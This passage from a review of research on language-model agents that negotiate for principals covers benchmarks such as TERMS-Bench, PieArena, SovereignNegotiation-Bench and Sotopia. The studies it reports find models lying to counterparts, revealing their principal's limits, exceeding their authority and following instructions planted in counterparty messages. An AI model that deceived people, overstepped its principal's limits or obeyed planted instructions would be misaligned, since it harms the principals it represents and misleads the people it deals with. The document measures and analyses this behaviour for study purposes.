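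When no acceptable deal was possible, twelve of the 13 agents never agreed to a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so in only 0.17% of episodes. But ten of the 13 walked away in fewer than 20% of these episodes. Claude Opus 4.6 walked away in only about 6%, and otherwise kept negotiating until the counterpart left or the rounds ran out, which protects the principal's money but wastes time. Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 walked away in roughly half of these episodes, and GPT-4o-mini in all of them.

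Small differences in surplus add up when an agent bargains repeatedly. In one version of TERMS-Bench, an agent starts with $100 and buys from a pool of suppliers over 50 periods while paying running costs. The five strongest of the seven models tested finished with $380 to $443 on average. Grok 4.20 averaged $110, while GPT-4o-mini averaged about $21 and went bankrupt in half of its runs. Each model had only four runs, so Grok's one bankruptcy may explain much of its low average.

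### Reading the other side and acting on it

Because Zhang and colleagues know the counterpart's hidden traits, they can tell the agent about them and see what changes. They compared three conditions. The agent had to work out the traits for itself, or it received the best estimate one could calculate from the counterpart's behaviour so far, or it received the true values. They also calculated a reference strategy for playing against this simulator. The difference between an agent's usual result and the reference result then splits into

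$$\underbrace{U_{\text{estimate}} - U_{\text{usual}}}_{\text{inference}} + \underbrace{U_{\text{truth}} - U_{\text{estimate}}}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{U_{\text{reference}} - U_{\text{truth}}}_{\text{action}},$$

where each $U$ is an average payoff. If an agent bargains badly only because it misreads people, the estimate should fix the problem. If it still does badly when it has the truth, the fault lies in how it acts.

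Action accounted for 98% of GPT-4o-mini's gap. For Claude Opus 4.7, the estimate closed 1% of the gap, and the truth closed more than all of it. Grok 4.20's gap was 18% inference and 82% uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.6's gap was 18% inference, 53% uncertainty and 29% action.

The uncertainty share is hard to interpret because an agent that knows the other side's exact limit has information that real negotiators almost never get. Some of its gain comes from that information and doesn't show that the agent was making a mistake before. The inference share is easier to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7 had a better estimate available and earned almost nothing from it.

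A further experiment provides the clearest case of a knowing-doing gap. GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini negotiated with increasing amounts of information about the counterpart, up to its exact limit, when a good strategy is to offer a price just inside that limit. Both models' stated beliefs matched the information almost perfectly. GPT-5's share of the surplus rose from 0.56 to 0.97, but GPT-4o-mini's went from 0.20 to 0.18 because it failed to use the limit it had correctly reported. GPT-5 reached only 0.64 when it was given the counterpart's rules, urgency and stance but not its limit.

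For all 13 models, the surplus was also lower when the counterpart's language revealed its stance than when it gave nothing away, even though the counterpart set prices by the same rules. The loss was modest, ranging from 0.009 to 0.063, and was statistically significant for nine models. Information about the other side's stance ought to have raised the surplus instead. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to agents conceding too much to friendly language and reacting badly to pressure. When they removed the messages altogether in a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 both got better prices in the deals they closed.

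The models' estimates of their opponents did not improve over the ten rounds either. This may be partly because easy negotiations end early, leaving harder ones in the later rounds. The agents may also do little to learn about their opponents. In the *LLM Rationalis?* house sales, listening and probing questions made up 30% of people's strategies and less than 5% of any model's.

A model's stated beliefs also don't fully reflect the information it holds. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares models' stated beliefs about an opponent with beliefs decoded from their internal activity during games with hidden information. The decoded beliefs were significantly more accurate. Models also failed to choose the actions that followed from their own beliefs. In GPT-5.4 mini, this second problem largely disappeared in games with two possible actions but returned in games with three,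 which is still far fewer than in a price negotiation.

TERMS-Bench covers only price, and its designers decided how the counterpart responds to firmness and concession, so a good score shows skill against these rules. The models' ranking still held up fairly well when Zhang and colleagues replaced the invented prices with ones based on Amazon's price history, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two sets of results.

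### Being told more and getting less

Giving agents more information about the other side may not help if they struggle to use it. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of identical models bargain over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. The buyer and seller named their prices at the same time, for up to six rounds. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Sometimes both knew each other's limits, sometimes only one did, and sometimes neither did.

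In all five models tested, an agent that knew the other side's limit got the smaller share of the surplus, when it should have got most of it. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller that knew the buyer's limit earned 28% of the surplus, compared with 46% when neither side knew the other's limit. A Claude Opus 4.7 buyer that knew the seller's limit earned 35%. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B showed the same pattern. Deal rates stayed between 97.5% and 100% throughout, so they would not have revealed the problem on their own.

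Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the informed agent conceded towards an extreme figure that the uninformed agent had set. A buyer that knows only a range for the seller's limit can open near the bottom of that range, and the seller then lowers its price even though it knows the buyer would pay much more. The informed agents also misled their opponents about their own limits, but gained nothing by it.

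A difference in opponents may explain why this result seems to contradict GPT-5's 97% against the simulated counterpart. The simulated counterpart may accept any offer inside its limit and grows more likely to do so as the deadline approaches, so knowing the limit helps a lot. Another model can keep demanding a larger share, and an informed agent has to resist those demands as well as know the limit. The Claude models in the grocery study also ran without extended reasoning, which may have made them weaker.

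In the car negotiations described earlier, where informed agents conceded without reliably getting anything back, Cosentino and colleagues also found that final deals followed the first price either side named much more closely than they followed what the agents valued. In another experiment, the agents had to write down a concession and a demand before every offer. Their individual offers then looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

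Newer models respond to information quite differently. In *Who Should Know What?* (November 2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. They told every agent to maximise its own gain. In the main tests, each model played against copies of itself. Some agents knew only the ranking of the other agents' values, while some knew the exact values. In the trading game, two agents exchanged units of two goods that they valued differently. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without talking. The figures show the share of the largest possible total gain that the agents achieved.

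| Game and model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Trade, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade, GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Trade, GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Auction, GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction, Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Exact values therefore lowered the total gain in all the auctions listed here, but their effect on trade depended on the model. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already found nearly all the gains from rankings alone, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna missed many of them. Good trades are also harder to find when there are more goods. With ten goods, exact values improved the results of nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged.

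Erdogan and colleagues separated finding a good deal from completing it. They scored the best opportunity that the agents' offers identified, then subtracted the score of the final outcome. In the auctions, the prices from Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 ranked buyers and sellers in an order that could have produced over 99% of the possible gains. The trades failed because sellers asked for more and buyers offered less. Suppose a seller's cost is 40 and a buyer values the item at 90. If the seller asks 50 and the buyer bids 75, they trade. If the seller knows the buyer's value and the buyer knows the seller's cost, the seller may ask 80 and the buyer may bid 50, so they don't trade.

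This differs from the usual failure of conceding too much, because these agents were trying hard to gain for themselves. Two skilled people might also miss a trade if they had one chance to name a price and no way to talk. A principal also cares more about its own gain than about total welfare. In the two-good trades where the second agent had more room to gain at the other's expense, GPT-6 Sol in that role gained 11.1 percentage points from the exact figures while its opponent lost 22.5, which hurt the market overall but helped whoever GPT-6 Sol represented.

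Deal rates can also mislead in direct bargaining over one item, because agents may agree more often but split the gains less evenly. With six messages allowed, exact information raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80% to 100%. Among the deals it reached, a score for how evenly the two sides shared the gains fell from 0.89 to 0.17, where 1 is an equal split. The side that made the first offer usually got most of the surplus. Grok sellers got 98.7% of it when they made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did.

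### Agreements that break the principal's instructions

An agreement can be bad even at a good price if the agent had no permission to accept it. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench to test this. It has 1,435 test scenarios in which an agent acts for someone, such as a person seeking a refund, disputing a bill or selling a used item. The principal, played by a program, states a value the agent may accept on its own and a lower one it must never go below. The agent has to ask before accepting anything between the two. The agent also holds private facts, and some documents that it may share only with permission. In 30% of scenarios, the principal raises the minimum partway through.

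The counterparty follows fixed rules too, but here its offers can depend on what the agent says. If the agent reveals its limit, the counterparty offers that amount and makes no further concessions. In one scenario, an internet provider had offered a credit of $140. The small open model Gemma 4 26B asked for $165 and added that its client would complain unless they agreed on at least $145. The provider offered $145, and they settled on that.

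Liu calls an episode a faithful success if the agent reaches a deal within its instructions, or walks away when no such deal exists, without breaking its limit, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential information. The 17 models' success rates ranged from 6% to 75%, while a simple rule-based agent reached 92%. Liu wrote its rules knowing how the scenarios were generated, including which words mark sensitive documents. The 92% shows that the scenarios are solvable, but it is a demanding standard for a model that has never seen them.

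All 17 models were open-weight, with up to 120 billion parameters, and came from families such as Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss, so no proprietary frontier models were included. Liu also turned reasoning off where possible and set it low for gpt-oss. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the strongest agents of late 2026 would do.

Across all the models, 48% of agreements broke at least one of the principal's instructions or confidences, compared with 18% for the best model. Models that closed more deals also tended to have more faithful successes (rank correlation 0.90), so deal rate ranked these models roughly correctly. But it is a poor guide to whether a principal should trust any particular agreement.

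Nearly all the models revealed their limit more often than they broke it, and many followed instructions planted in the counterparty's messages. When Liu added one sentence disclosing the limit to the rule-based agent's messages, the agent's average share of the obtainable surplus fell from 0.70 to zero. This is a worst case, because the counterparty in Liu's test exploits a known limit perfectly, which the models in the grocery study failed to do.

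Because each situation appears with seven different tactics, the benchmark can also show which kinds of pressure work. False deadlines and invented company policies made almost no difference to faithful success. Low opening offers reduced it by 7 percentage points, stonewalling reduced it by 9, and planted instructions reduced it the most.

### Which explanations the tests support

These studies test one of the four explanations set out at the start, that the agent doesn't know the tactic, less directly than the others. They mostly check what an agent knows about its opponent and seldom ask it to explain how to bargain. Advice may help. When Zhang and colleagues used an automatic method to improve GPT-5's strategy instructions, its score rose from 0.674 to 0.776, which closed 38% of the gap to a bargainer with full information. The new instructions may have taught GPT-5 something it didn't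 know or reminded it of something it did.

The evidence is strongest that agents fail to turn information into the right move. GPT-4o-mini had the exact limit but could not use it, and in the grocery and car negotiations, having information did not improve the agents' results. In stronger models, the problem looks more like trouble recognising which move the situation requires. GPT-5 played almost perfectly when the right price was obvious, but much worse when it had to choose under uncertainty.

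There is some evidence that agents do badly because they give way under pressure, mainly that they lost surplus when the counterpart's language was more revealing. But false deadlines and invented policies didn't sway even small open models, which suggests that pressure alone doesn't explain most bad results.

None of these tests can settle whether an agent has adopted the other side's interests. An agent that follows a planted instruction serves the wrong party in practice, but it may be unable to tell whose instructions it should follow. The auction results suggest that the newer models have not adopted the other side's interests, since Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 lost trades by demanding too much for themselves.

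## Comparisons with human negotiators

People also follow anchors, miss trades and accept bad deals, so a model with these weaknesses may bargain no worse than the person it replaces. Researchers test this by putting people and models through the same negotiation. Zhu and colleagues did this in PieArena with students finishing a negotiation course at an American business school.

### How PieArena works

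Each side receives private instructions that state what every possible term is worth to it and what it gets if they don't reach a deal in time (its BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement). The two then exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds. To close a deal, one side sends the full terms in a fixed format and the other confirms the same terms. A program then computes the payoffs.

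| Scenario | Subject | Who played |
|---|---|---|
| SnyderMed | Job offer with several terms | Pairs of students; each model with its own copy |
| Hire Talent | A similar job offer | Students against GPT-5; models against each other |
| IP License | Upfront payment, plus a bonus if regulators approve an invention | Models against each other |
| Service Quote | Price of a contractor's job | Models against each other |
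| Main Street | Price of a small property | Students against GPT-5 |
| Site Purchase | Sale of a site, with no acceptable deal | Each model with its own copy |

In IP License, the inventor and the firm can both gain from their difference of opinion, because the inventor is more optimistic about approval. Suppose the inventor puts the chance at 50% and the firm at 10%. A $10 million bonus, payable only on approval, is then worth $5 million on average to the inventor and costs the firm $1 million on average, each by its own estimate. Both gain if the firm offers a larger bonus and a smaller upfront payment.

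The study includes 167 sessions with students. In 144 of them, a student negotiated with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and in the other 23, two students negotiated with each other.

### Walking away from an impossible deal

In Site Purchase, the buyer insists on full freedom to use the site, and the seller will sell only if its current use continues. Neither will give way at any price. But their price limits overlap, so a model that considers only price will treat a deal as possible.

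Zhu and colleagues used this scenario to screen 326 chat models. They tested the 232 that responded reliably enough, having each one play both sides in six negotiations. Of those 232 models, 83, more than a third, agreed to a sale at least once. Almost every model in TERMS-Bench refused impossible deals, but those were mostly leading models of 2026, and they only had to compare a price with a limit.

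The 149 models then had to complete SnyderMed six times, each time with matching terms that left both sides better off than walking away. Only 20 did. The researchers dropped models that were slow, unstable, no longer available or nearly identical to another, and added some newly released ones, ending up with 13. The results below therefore compare students with an unusually capable group of models. The students went through no such screening, although admission to an elite business school is selective.

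### Creating joint value

SnyderMed allows the most direct comparison, because student pairs played it as well as pairs of copies of the same model. The score is the total pie as a fraction of the largest possible pie. The 23 student pairs averaged 0.874. The table gives each model's average over its completed deals, with the number of deals out of 20 attempts in brackets.

| Model | On its own | With scaffolding |
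|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 (19) | 0.970 (19) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 (20) | 0.948 (18) |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 (19) | 0.962 (15) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 (18) | 0.895 (16) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 (19) | 0.903 (20) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 (20) | 0.860 (12) |

Without scaffolding, three of the 13 models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4) did significantly better than the students, six did significantly worse, and four did not differ significantly from them. A model's age doesn't fully explain this, since Claude Opus 4.5 came out about three months after GPT-5 but did not do significantly better than the students.

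The scaffolding adds two private steps before each message. In the first, the model summarises the offers so far and infers what the other side cares about. In the second, it plans its next move, including a package to propose. With both steps, six models improved significantly and none remained significantly below the students. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro changed little because they had little room to improve.

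When Zhu and colleagues tested the summary step alone, it made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.5, which improved only when the planning step was added. The same model wrote both the plan and the message, so it could find better deals than it reached unaided. This looks like a knowing-doing gap, but the planning instructions tell the model to trade issues that matter little to it for ones that matter more, so they may have supplied part of the knowledge.

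The averages also leave out failed negotiations, which makes the gains look more general than they are. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a valid agreement in all 20 attempts on its own but in only 12 with scaffolding. If each failure counts as zero, scaffolding lowers its average from 0.75 to 0.52 and Grok 3's from 0.81 to 0.72, but still raises Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.76 to 0.90. Some of the failures may be clerical errors, since a deal counted only if both sides submitted exactly the same terms.

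### Ranking the models

To rank the models against each other, Zhu and colleagues estimated a skill score for each from the shares of the pie it won in cross-play. Counting wins would have treated a 51% share the same as a 90% share. Their formula for the share that the first side can expect is

$$\mu = \operatorname{logistic}\left(\theta_i - \theta_j + \gamma x + \phi_s\right),$$

where $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the skills of the two models. $x$ is 1 if the first side speaks first and −1 if it speaks second, so $\gamma$ measures the effect of speaking first. $\phi_s$ is the advantage of the first side's role in scenario $s$. The logistic function turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into one half. Actual shares vary around this expected value.

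In Service Quote, for example, GPT-5 had a skill of 0.46 without scaffolding and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 had −0.55. Leaving aside role and speaking order, that difference of 1.01 gives GPT-5 an expected 73% of the pie. Between two equally skilled models, a model in the stronger role could expect about 62%, and a model that spoke first could expect about 46%.

GPT-5 came first overall, both with and without scaffolding. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest estimate in the multi-issue scenarios without scaffolding, though several models were close behind, and it came 11th of 13 on price alone. It had also done poorly at creating joint value when negotiating with a copy of itself. A model can therefore be good at winning a large share of a deal but poor at finding the best deal, although its principal needs it to do both.

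The models rarely accepted deals worse than walking away. Even the least reliable, ERNIE 4.5, avoided such deals in 95% of its agreements. Some models, however, could not calculate their own payoffs. GPT-4.1 reported its payoff correctly in 5% of multi-issue deals, compared with 100% for GPT-5.2. These errors don't necessarily mean that a model lacks the strategy of comparing packages.

### GPT-5 against trained students

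In Main Street, students sold a property to GPT-5, with a surplus of $200,000 to divide. In a balanced sample of 68 completed deals, GPT-5 gained an average of $120,551 and the students $79,449, so GPT-5 took the 60.3% share mentioned earlier. Its share was 58% without scaffolding and 62% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

GPT-5 always played the buyer, so some of its lead may come from having an easier role. In the earlier NegotiationArena tests, models did better as buyers than as sellers, and the role effect in Service Quote was large enough to produce a split like this one between equally skilled negotiators. Zhu and colleagues did not have students play this scenario against each other, so their results don't show whether a student buyer would also have taken more than half.

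Hire Talent avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the roles at random. It was also a harder test for GPT-5, since the students had just been coached in trading issues. GPT-5 had its scaffolding throughout. In a balanced sample of 40 deals, the students took 53.8% of the pie, with a 95% confidence interval from 44.5% to 62.9%, which is compatible with a modest lead for either side. Zhu and colleagues conclude only that there is no evidence of a medium or large difference.

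A principal therefore had little reason to expect a trained student to negotiate better terms than GPT-5. The same can't be assumed of Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did not play against students.

### How often the models lied

Zhu and colleagues also measured lying in the games between models. A judge model compared each statement with the speaker's private instructions and counted it as a lie if the speaker invented a fact or misstated its own limits or a rule. A vague remark about a tight budget did not count. Without scaffolding, Gemini 3 Pro told 0.40 lies per message, GPT-5.2 0.34, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.32, GPT-5 0.23 and Grok 4 0.11.

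Several models lied much more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lying rate rose from 0.23 in the multi-issue scenarios to 0.50 in Service Quote, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 0.06 to 0.47, though Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 0.48 to 0.24. To explain the increases, Zhu and colleagues suggest that price haggling depends more on claims the other side can't check, such as rival quotes.

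Models that lied more tended to get slightly better results. In multi-issue deals, a model that told one more lie per message than its opponent took about 3 percentage points more of the value being divided. Most differences in lying were smaller, so the typical advantage was under 2 points. This is a correlation, so the lies may not have caused the better results.

GPT-5 was the judge because its counts came closest to those of two people who read 96 transcripts (a correlation of 0.755). Eight candidate judges agreed only weakly with each other about lies, so small differences between models mean little, though the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 is too large to dismiss. The rates come from games between models, so they can't show whether the models lie more than the students would.

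### People bargaining with GPT-5.4

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in Osaka that used a simpler game with no conversation. The 78 participants each played ten rounds. One group of 26 bargained with each other, while the other two groups knowingly bargained with GPT-5.4.

In each round, two players divide 100 points. The first player makes an offer, and if the second player refuses, the second makes a counteroffer. If the first player refuses the counteroffer, the first makes a final offer, and if the second refuses that, both get nothing. With each new stage, the first player's points keep 60% of their previous value and the second player's keep 40%.

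If both players care only about their own points, one can work out the best play backwards. At the last stage, the first player can demand practically all 100 points. One stage earlier, it will therefore accept 60, because 60 then is worth as much to it as 100 later. That leaves the second player with 40 points, which the delay reduces to

$$40 \times 0.4 = 16.$$

The second player should thus accept any opening offer above 16.

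People were far more generous than the purely selfish player assumed in the theory, offering an average of 41.7 points to each other and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 opened with exactly 40 points in 253 of its 260 offers, so it played much more like a person than like the selfish player.

GPT-5.4 refused 41 of the 260 opening offers it received. Its counteroffers left it with about 41 points on average, worth less than 17 after the delay. In 40 of the 41 cases, it would have done better by accepting the opening offer. The counteroffers were close to what the theory recommends, so the mistake was refusing the opening offers.

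Like GPT-5.4, people often refused an offer and then made a counteroffer that was worse for themselves. In the group that bargained with GPT-5.4 for their own earnings alone, this happened in all 18 cases where people refused its opening offer. Among people bargaining with each other, it happened in 11 of 15 cases. Fu and colleagues interpret such refusals by people as a way of punishing unfairness. GPT-5.4 may have learned this behavior from human writing, or it may have failed to account for the delay.

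People who moved first earned more against GPT-5.4 than against another person (56.3 points versus 51.4), while those who moved second earned slightly less (36.7 versus 38.0). Pairs of people failed to reach an agreement in 8.5% of rounds, compared with 1.9% in this GPT-5.4 group.

An agent may also get worse offers simply because it is an AI. Before GPT-5.4 had done anything, the opening offers it received were 3.5 points lower than those made to people. In the third group, participants knew that their own payment might depend on what an AI agent had earned. They accepted 97.6% of GPT-5.4's opening offers below 50, compared with 86.0% in the other GPT-5.4 group. People may be more willing to accept an agent's terms when its earnings go to a person.

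### Similar totals, different styles

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people with several leading models in a game where players trade coloured chips that each player values differently. People and models gained similar totals within their own groups but bargained differently. The models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. A purpose-built program that updated its estimates of the other players' values gained the most, making aggressive proposals that others often refused.

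Vaccaro and Curhan describe a similar pattern in a study of supply-chain bargaining by Kirshner and colleagues (2026), in which models were more likely than people to reach a deal. They say this could make supply chains more efficient but more unequal. In a study by Chen and Huang (2026), summarised by Fu and colleagues, people playing retailers bargained with models playing suppliers. The results were mostly similar to those of bargaining between people. But when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only formal offers, the models obtained higher wholesale prices.

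In the house sales in *LLM Rationalis?*, people adapted to changes in leverage better than the models did. GPT-4.1-nano, for instance, opened near the top of the seller's range whether its bargaining position was strong or weak. The study concludes that negotiating ability does not improve with better models, but it tested only small models, and the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in SnyderMed is strong evidence against that conclusion.

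### Conditions outside the laboratory

All these games end after a set number of moves, which protects an agent that gives way under pressure. A student in PieArena had six rounds and one attempt. In the Osaka study, people played ten rounds and remembered earlier ones, but GPT-5.4 kept no memory between rounds. The human players' opening offers fell over the ten rounds, whether they faced a person or GPT-5.4. Real customers can come back the next day with a new argument and tell others what worked, as they did in Anthropic's shop.

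Students are a reasonable stand-in for people with some training. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Herbst and Schwarz in which professional negotiators did not significantly outperform trained students. But the PieArena students were playing for feedback, course credit and a $200 lottery prize, and someone selling their own property would probably prepare more carefully. Most of the Osaka participants were students in fields such as engineering and medicine, so their results are weak evidence about experienced negotiators.

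The instructions also gave the value of every term and the exact point at which to walk away. Working these out is much of what a principal would need from an agent. A person who asks an agent to negotiate a job offer may never have decided how much salary a later start date is worth, and the agent would have to find out by asking. Some aims, such as staying on good terms with a future manager, may have no agreed value.

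## Sotopia: role-played social goals

Sotopia is a role-playing test of everyday social goals, introduced in *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). Two characters talk, each with a private goal, such as getting a partner to stop texting during video calls or getting a share of a friend's blanket without annoying the friend. A judge then scores how well each character did.

### How an episode works

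GPT-4 wrote most of the material, and the researchers checked and corrected it. Sotopia has 40 characters, each with an age, a job, personality traits, values, a decision-making style and a secret. One is a software developer who secretly leaks classified government information. Another is an environmental activist who hides that he comes from an oil family.

Sotopia also has 90 scenes, such as two strangers meeting at a party, each with a goal for each character. Zhou and colleagues matched every scene with five suitable pairs of characters, which gives 450 tasks. Strangers see nothing of each other's profile, while friends, relatives and partners see everything except the secret. Neither character sees the other's goal.

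The two then take turns, up to a limit of 20. At each turn, a model receives the scene, its own character and goal, and everything that has happened so far. It chooses to speak, gesture, take a physical action such as playing music, do nothing, or leave, and writes out what it says or does. The episode ends when one character leaves or the turns run out. A judge, originally GPT-4, then reads the episode, scores each character on seven dimensions, and gives reasons for the scores.

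### Scoring a phone sale

In one scene, the seller asks $650 for a new Samsung Galaxy S8. The buyer, a 21-year-old art student, has a target of $454, and the seller, a graphic designer, has a target of $610. Each is told to expect a bonus for beating the target and a penalty for missing it by a lot.

The instructions give each side a target price but no reservation price, the price at which it should walk away, so the surplus can't be calculated. No price can satisfy both targets, so the judge has to decide how much credit a buyer deserves for paying, say, $530.

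The table shows how a judge might score a buyer who opens at $454 and pays $530. The scores are invented, but they follow the guidance Zhou and colleagues gave their human raters. For example, a friendly agreement deserves only 0 or 1 for the relationship, because 5 is for something like strangers becoming best friends.

| Dimension | Range | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | 4 | Got the phone, but paid $76 over the target |
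| Believability | 0 to 10 | 9 | Spoke naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | 3 | Learned a little about the phone |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | 0 | Kept the character's secret |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 1 | Parted on good terms |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | 0 | Broke no norms or laws |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | 1 | Paid less than the asking price |

The overall score is the plain average of the seven scores, here 18/7, or about 2.6. If the buyer had paid $450 and scored 10 for the goal, the overall score would have risen only to 3.4. The highest possible overall score is 40/7, or about 5.7. Even a large failure on the goal lowers the average only slightly, so the goal completion score is a better measure of whether an agent achieved its goal.

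### The original results

Zhou and colleagues tested four models from 2023, all now long out of date. The table shows each model's average goal score across different partners. Human raters scored only a sample of the episodes and did not rate MPT-30B.

| Model | Goal score from GPT-4 | Goal score from people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.62 | 7.30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.45 | 5.19 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.38 | 4.27 |
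| MPT-30B | 4.10 | – |

Stronger models often did worse when paired with a weak partner. In one episode, GPT-4 was trying to find out whether it and Llama 2 had a friend in common. It pointed out that Llama 2 hadn't answered its question, but Llama 2 still didn't answer, and both failed. Models also gave away secrets without being asked. One model, playing a prisoner who wanted a fellow inmate to confess, opened by revealing that its character had covered up a brother's crime.

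To compare GPT-4 with people, Zhou and colleagues picked the 20 tasks that looked hardest for GPT-4, which they called Sotopia-hard. People played these tasks against GPT-4 and against each other, without knowing which kind of partner they had. For goal completion, GPT-4 scored 4.85 against people, while people scored 5.95 against GPT-4 and 6.15 against each other. Human raters gave GPT-4 5.25, people playing against GPT-4 6.53, and people playing against each other 6.05, and only the 6.53 was significantly higher than GPT-4's score.

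The comparison is biased against GPT-4 because the researchers chose tasks on which it had done poorly. People did better than GPT-4 on those tasks, but the comparison doesn't show whether they would have done better on the other 430. It also includes only 60 conversations.

The transcripts are more informative about what went wrong. In the phone sale, GPT-4 sometimes opened with a bid of exactly $454, its own target, so further haggling could only push the price above it. A person playing the same buyer bid $400, arguing that a private sale came with no warranty. The seller in that conversation, apparently GPT-4, had just lowered its price to $620 and volunteered that this was slightly above its target.

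GPT-4 was also quick to compromise. When two characters disagreed about what music to play, it tended to suggest that each choose a few songs, while people tended to hold out for what they wanted. It used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people, partly because it restated what the other side had said before answering. Zhou and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback had made it overly helpful. If so, GPT-4 was partly serving the other character, though it could also have made its opening bid simply because it didn't consider a lower one.

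### Scores in late 2026

Recent models score far higher. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports goal scores of 8.19 for Qwen3.8-Flash and 8.09 for DeepSeek-v4-Flash on the hard tasks when the models reason before each turn. Both are lighter than their makers' flagship models.

These scores aren't directly comparable to GPT-4's 4.85. In the new study, GPT-4o was both the partner and the judge, while in 2023 GPT-4's partners were people and its judge was GPT-4. The hard set has also changed. *SocialRL* (2026) describes the current set as 14 scenarios with five pairs of characters each, for a total of 70 tasks. Chen and colleagues had no human players, so their results don't show whether these models have overtaken people.

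Qwen and DeepSeek still make the old mistake of opening with an offer that leaves no room to bargain. In one task, a buyer wants an item for about $14. Without reasoning, neither model ever opened below $14 in 15 attempts. With reasoning, Qwen did so twice and DeepSeek never did. Yet in the reasoning that the researchers reviewed, the models did consider leaving room to bargain.

The models did better when the researchers changed only the format of the conversation. The models delivered each line of dialogue through a tool call, the kind of command used to run a web search, and received the other character's reply as the tool's result. They could also still see their earlier reasoning. Both models then opened below $14 in 5 of 15 attempts, and their goal scores across all the hard tasks rose to 8.66 and 8.41. Keeping the earlier reasoning in an ordinary conversation did not help Qwen, which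 scored 8.01.

The model and its instructions about the goal were the same in both formats, so the weaker openings are unlikely to come from missing knowledge. This is fairly good evidence that models of late 2026 have a knowing-doing gap. However, the counts are small, and Chen and colleagues examined this task closely because the new format had helped so much there.

### Writing both sides of a conversation

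A single model can also write both sides of a negotiation. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, compared this with interaction between separate agents by running Sotopia's tasks in three ways. In the script version, one model saw both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the entire conversation in one go. In the agents version, two copies of the model each played one character and saw only that character's information. The mindreaders version also used two agents, but each could see the other's goal and secret.

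The researchers ran 450 conversations per model in each version, using GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, with GPT-4 as the judge. These models are old, so the figures are out of date, but the logic of the experiment is still clear. These are the average goal scores.

| Model | Agents | Mindreaders | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

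This is direct evidence about the gap between knowing how to achieve a social goal and achieving it, because the same model attempts the same task both as scriptwriter and as participant, and the same judge scores both. Most studies of this gap have to compare a quiz with a negotiation, which differ in many ways. Here, a model that could write a conversation in which both characters largely achieved their goals did worse when it had to take part in one. Human raters also found the scripts substantially more natural than the conversations between agents, which were wordy and repetitive.

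But an author has two advantages over a participant. It knows what both characters want, and it decides what both of them say. The mindreaders version removes the first advantage. The full difference between script and agents then splits into

$$\underbrace{G_{\text{mindreaders}} - G_{\text{agents}}}_{\text{information}} + \underbrace{G_{\text{script}} - G_{\text{mindreaders}}}_{\text{everything else}},$$

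where each $G$ is an average goal score. For GPT-3.5, information accounts for 0.50 of the 1.49 points, or about a third. For Mixtral it accounts for 0.81 of 0.91, or nearly all.

Mixtral therefore struggled mostly because it lacked information, though an agent can often get information by asking. GPT-3.5 did much worse than in its own scripts even when it could see everything. Some of that gap may come from failing to act on what it knew. Some must come from a script writer's control over both characters, since the writer can simply have the seller say yes.

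Two of the tasks show how this works. In one, two strangers at a party each have a list of friends and have to find out whether they have one in common without reading out their lists. Both want the same thing, so neither needs persuading. Mindreaders did about as well as scripts here, and agents did much worse. In the scripts, a character would ask almost at once whether the other knew Jacob, the one friend they shared. On average, the shared friend's name first came up 13% of the way into a script and 39% of the way into a conversation between agents. The scripts' author was using knowledge that the character didn't have, so the scripts contained no example of how to find a mutual friend.

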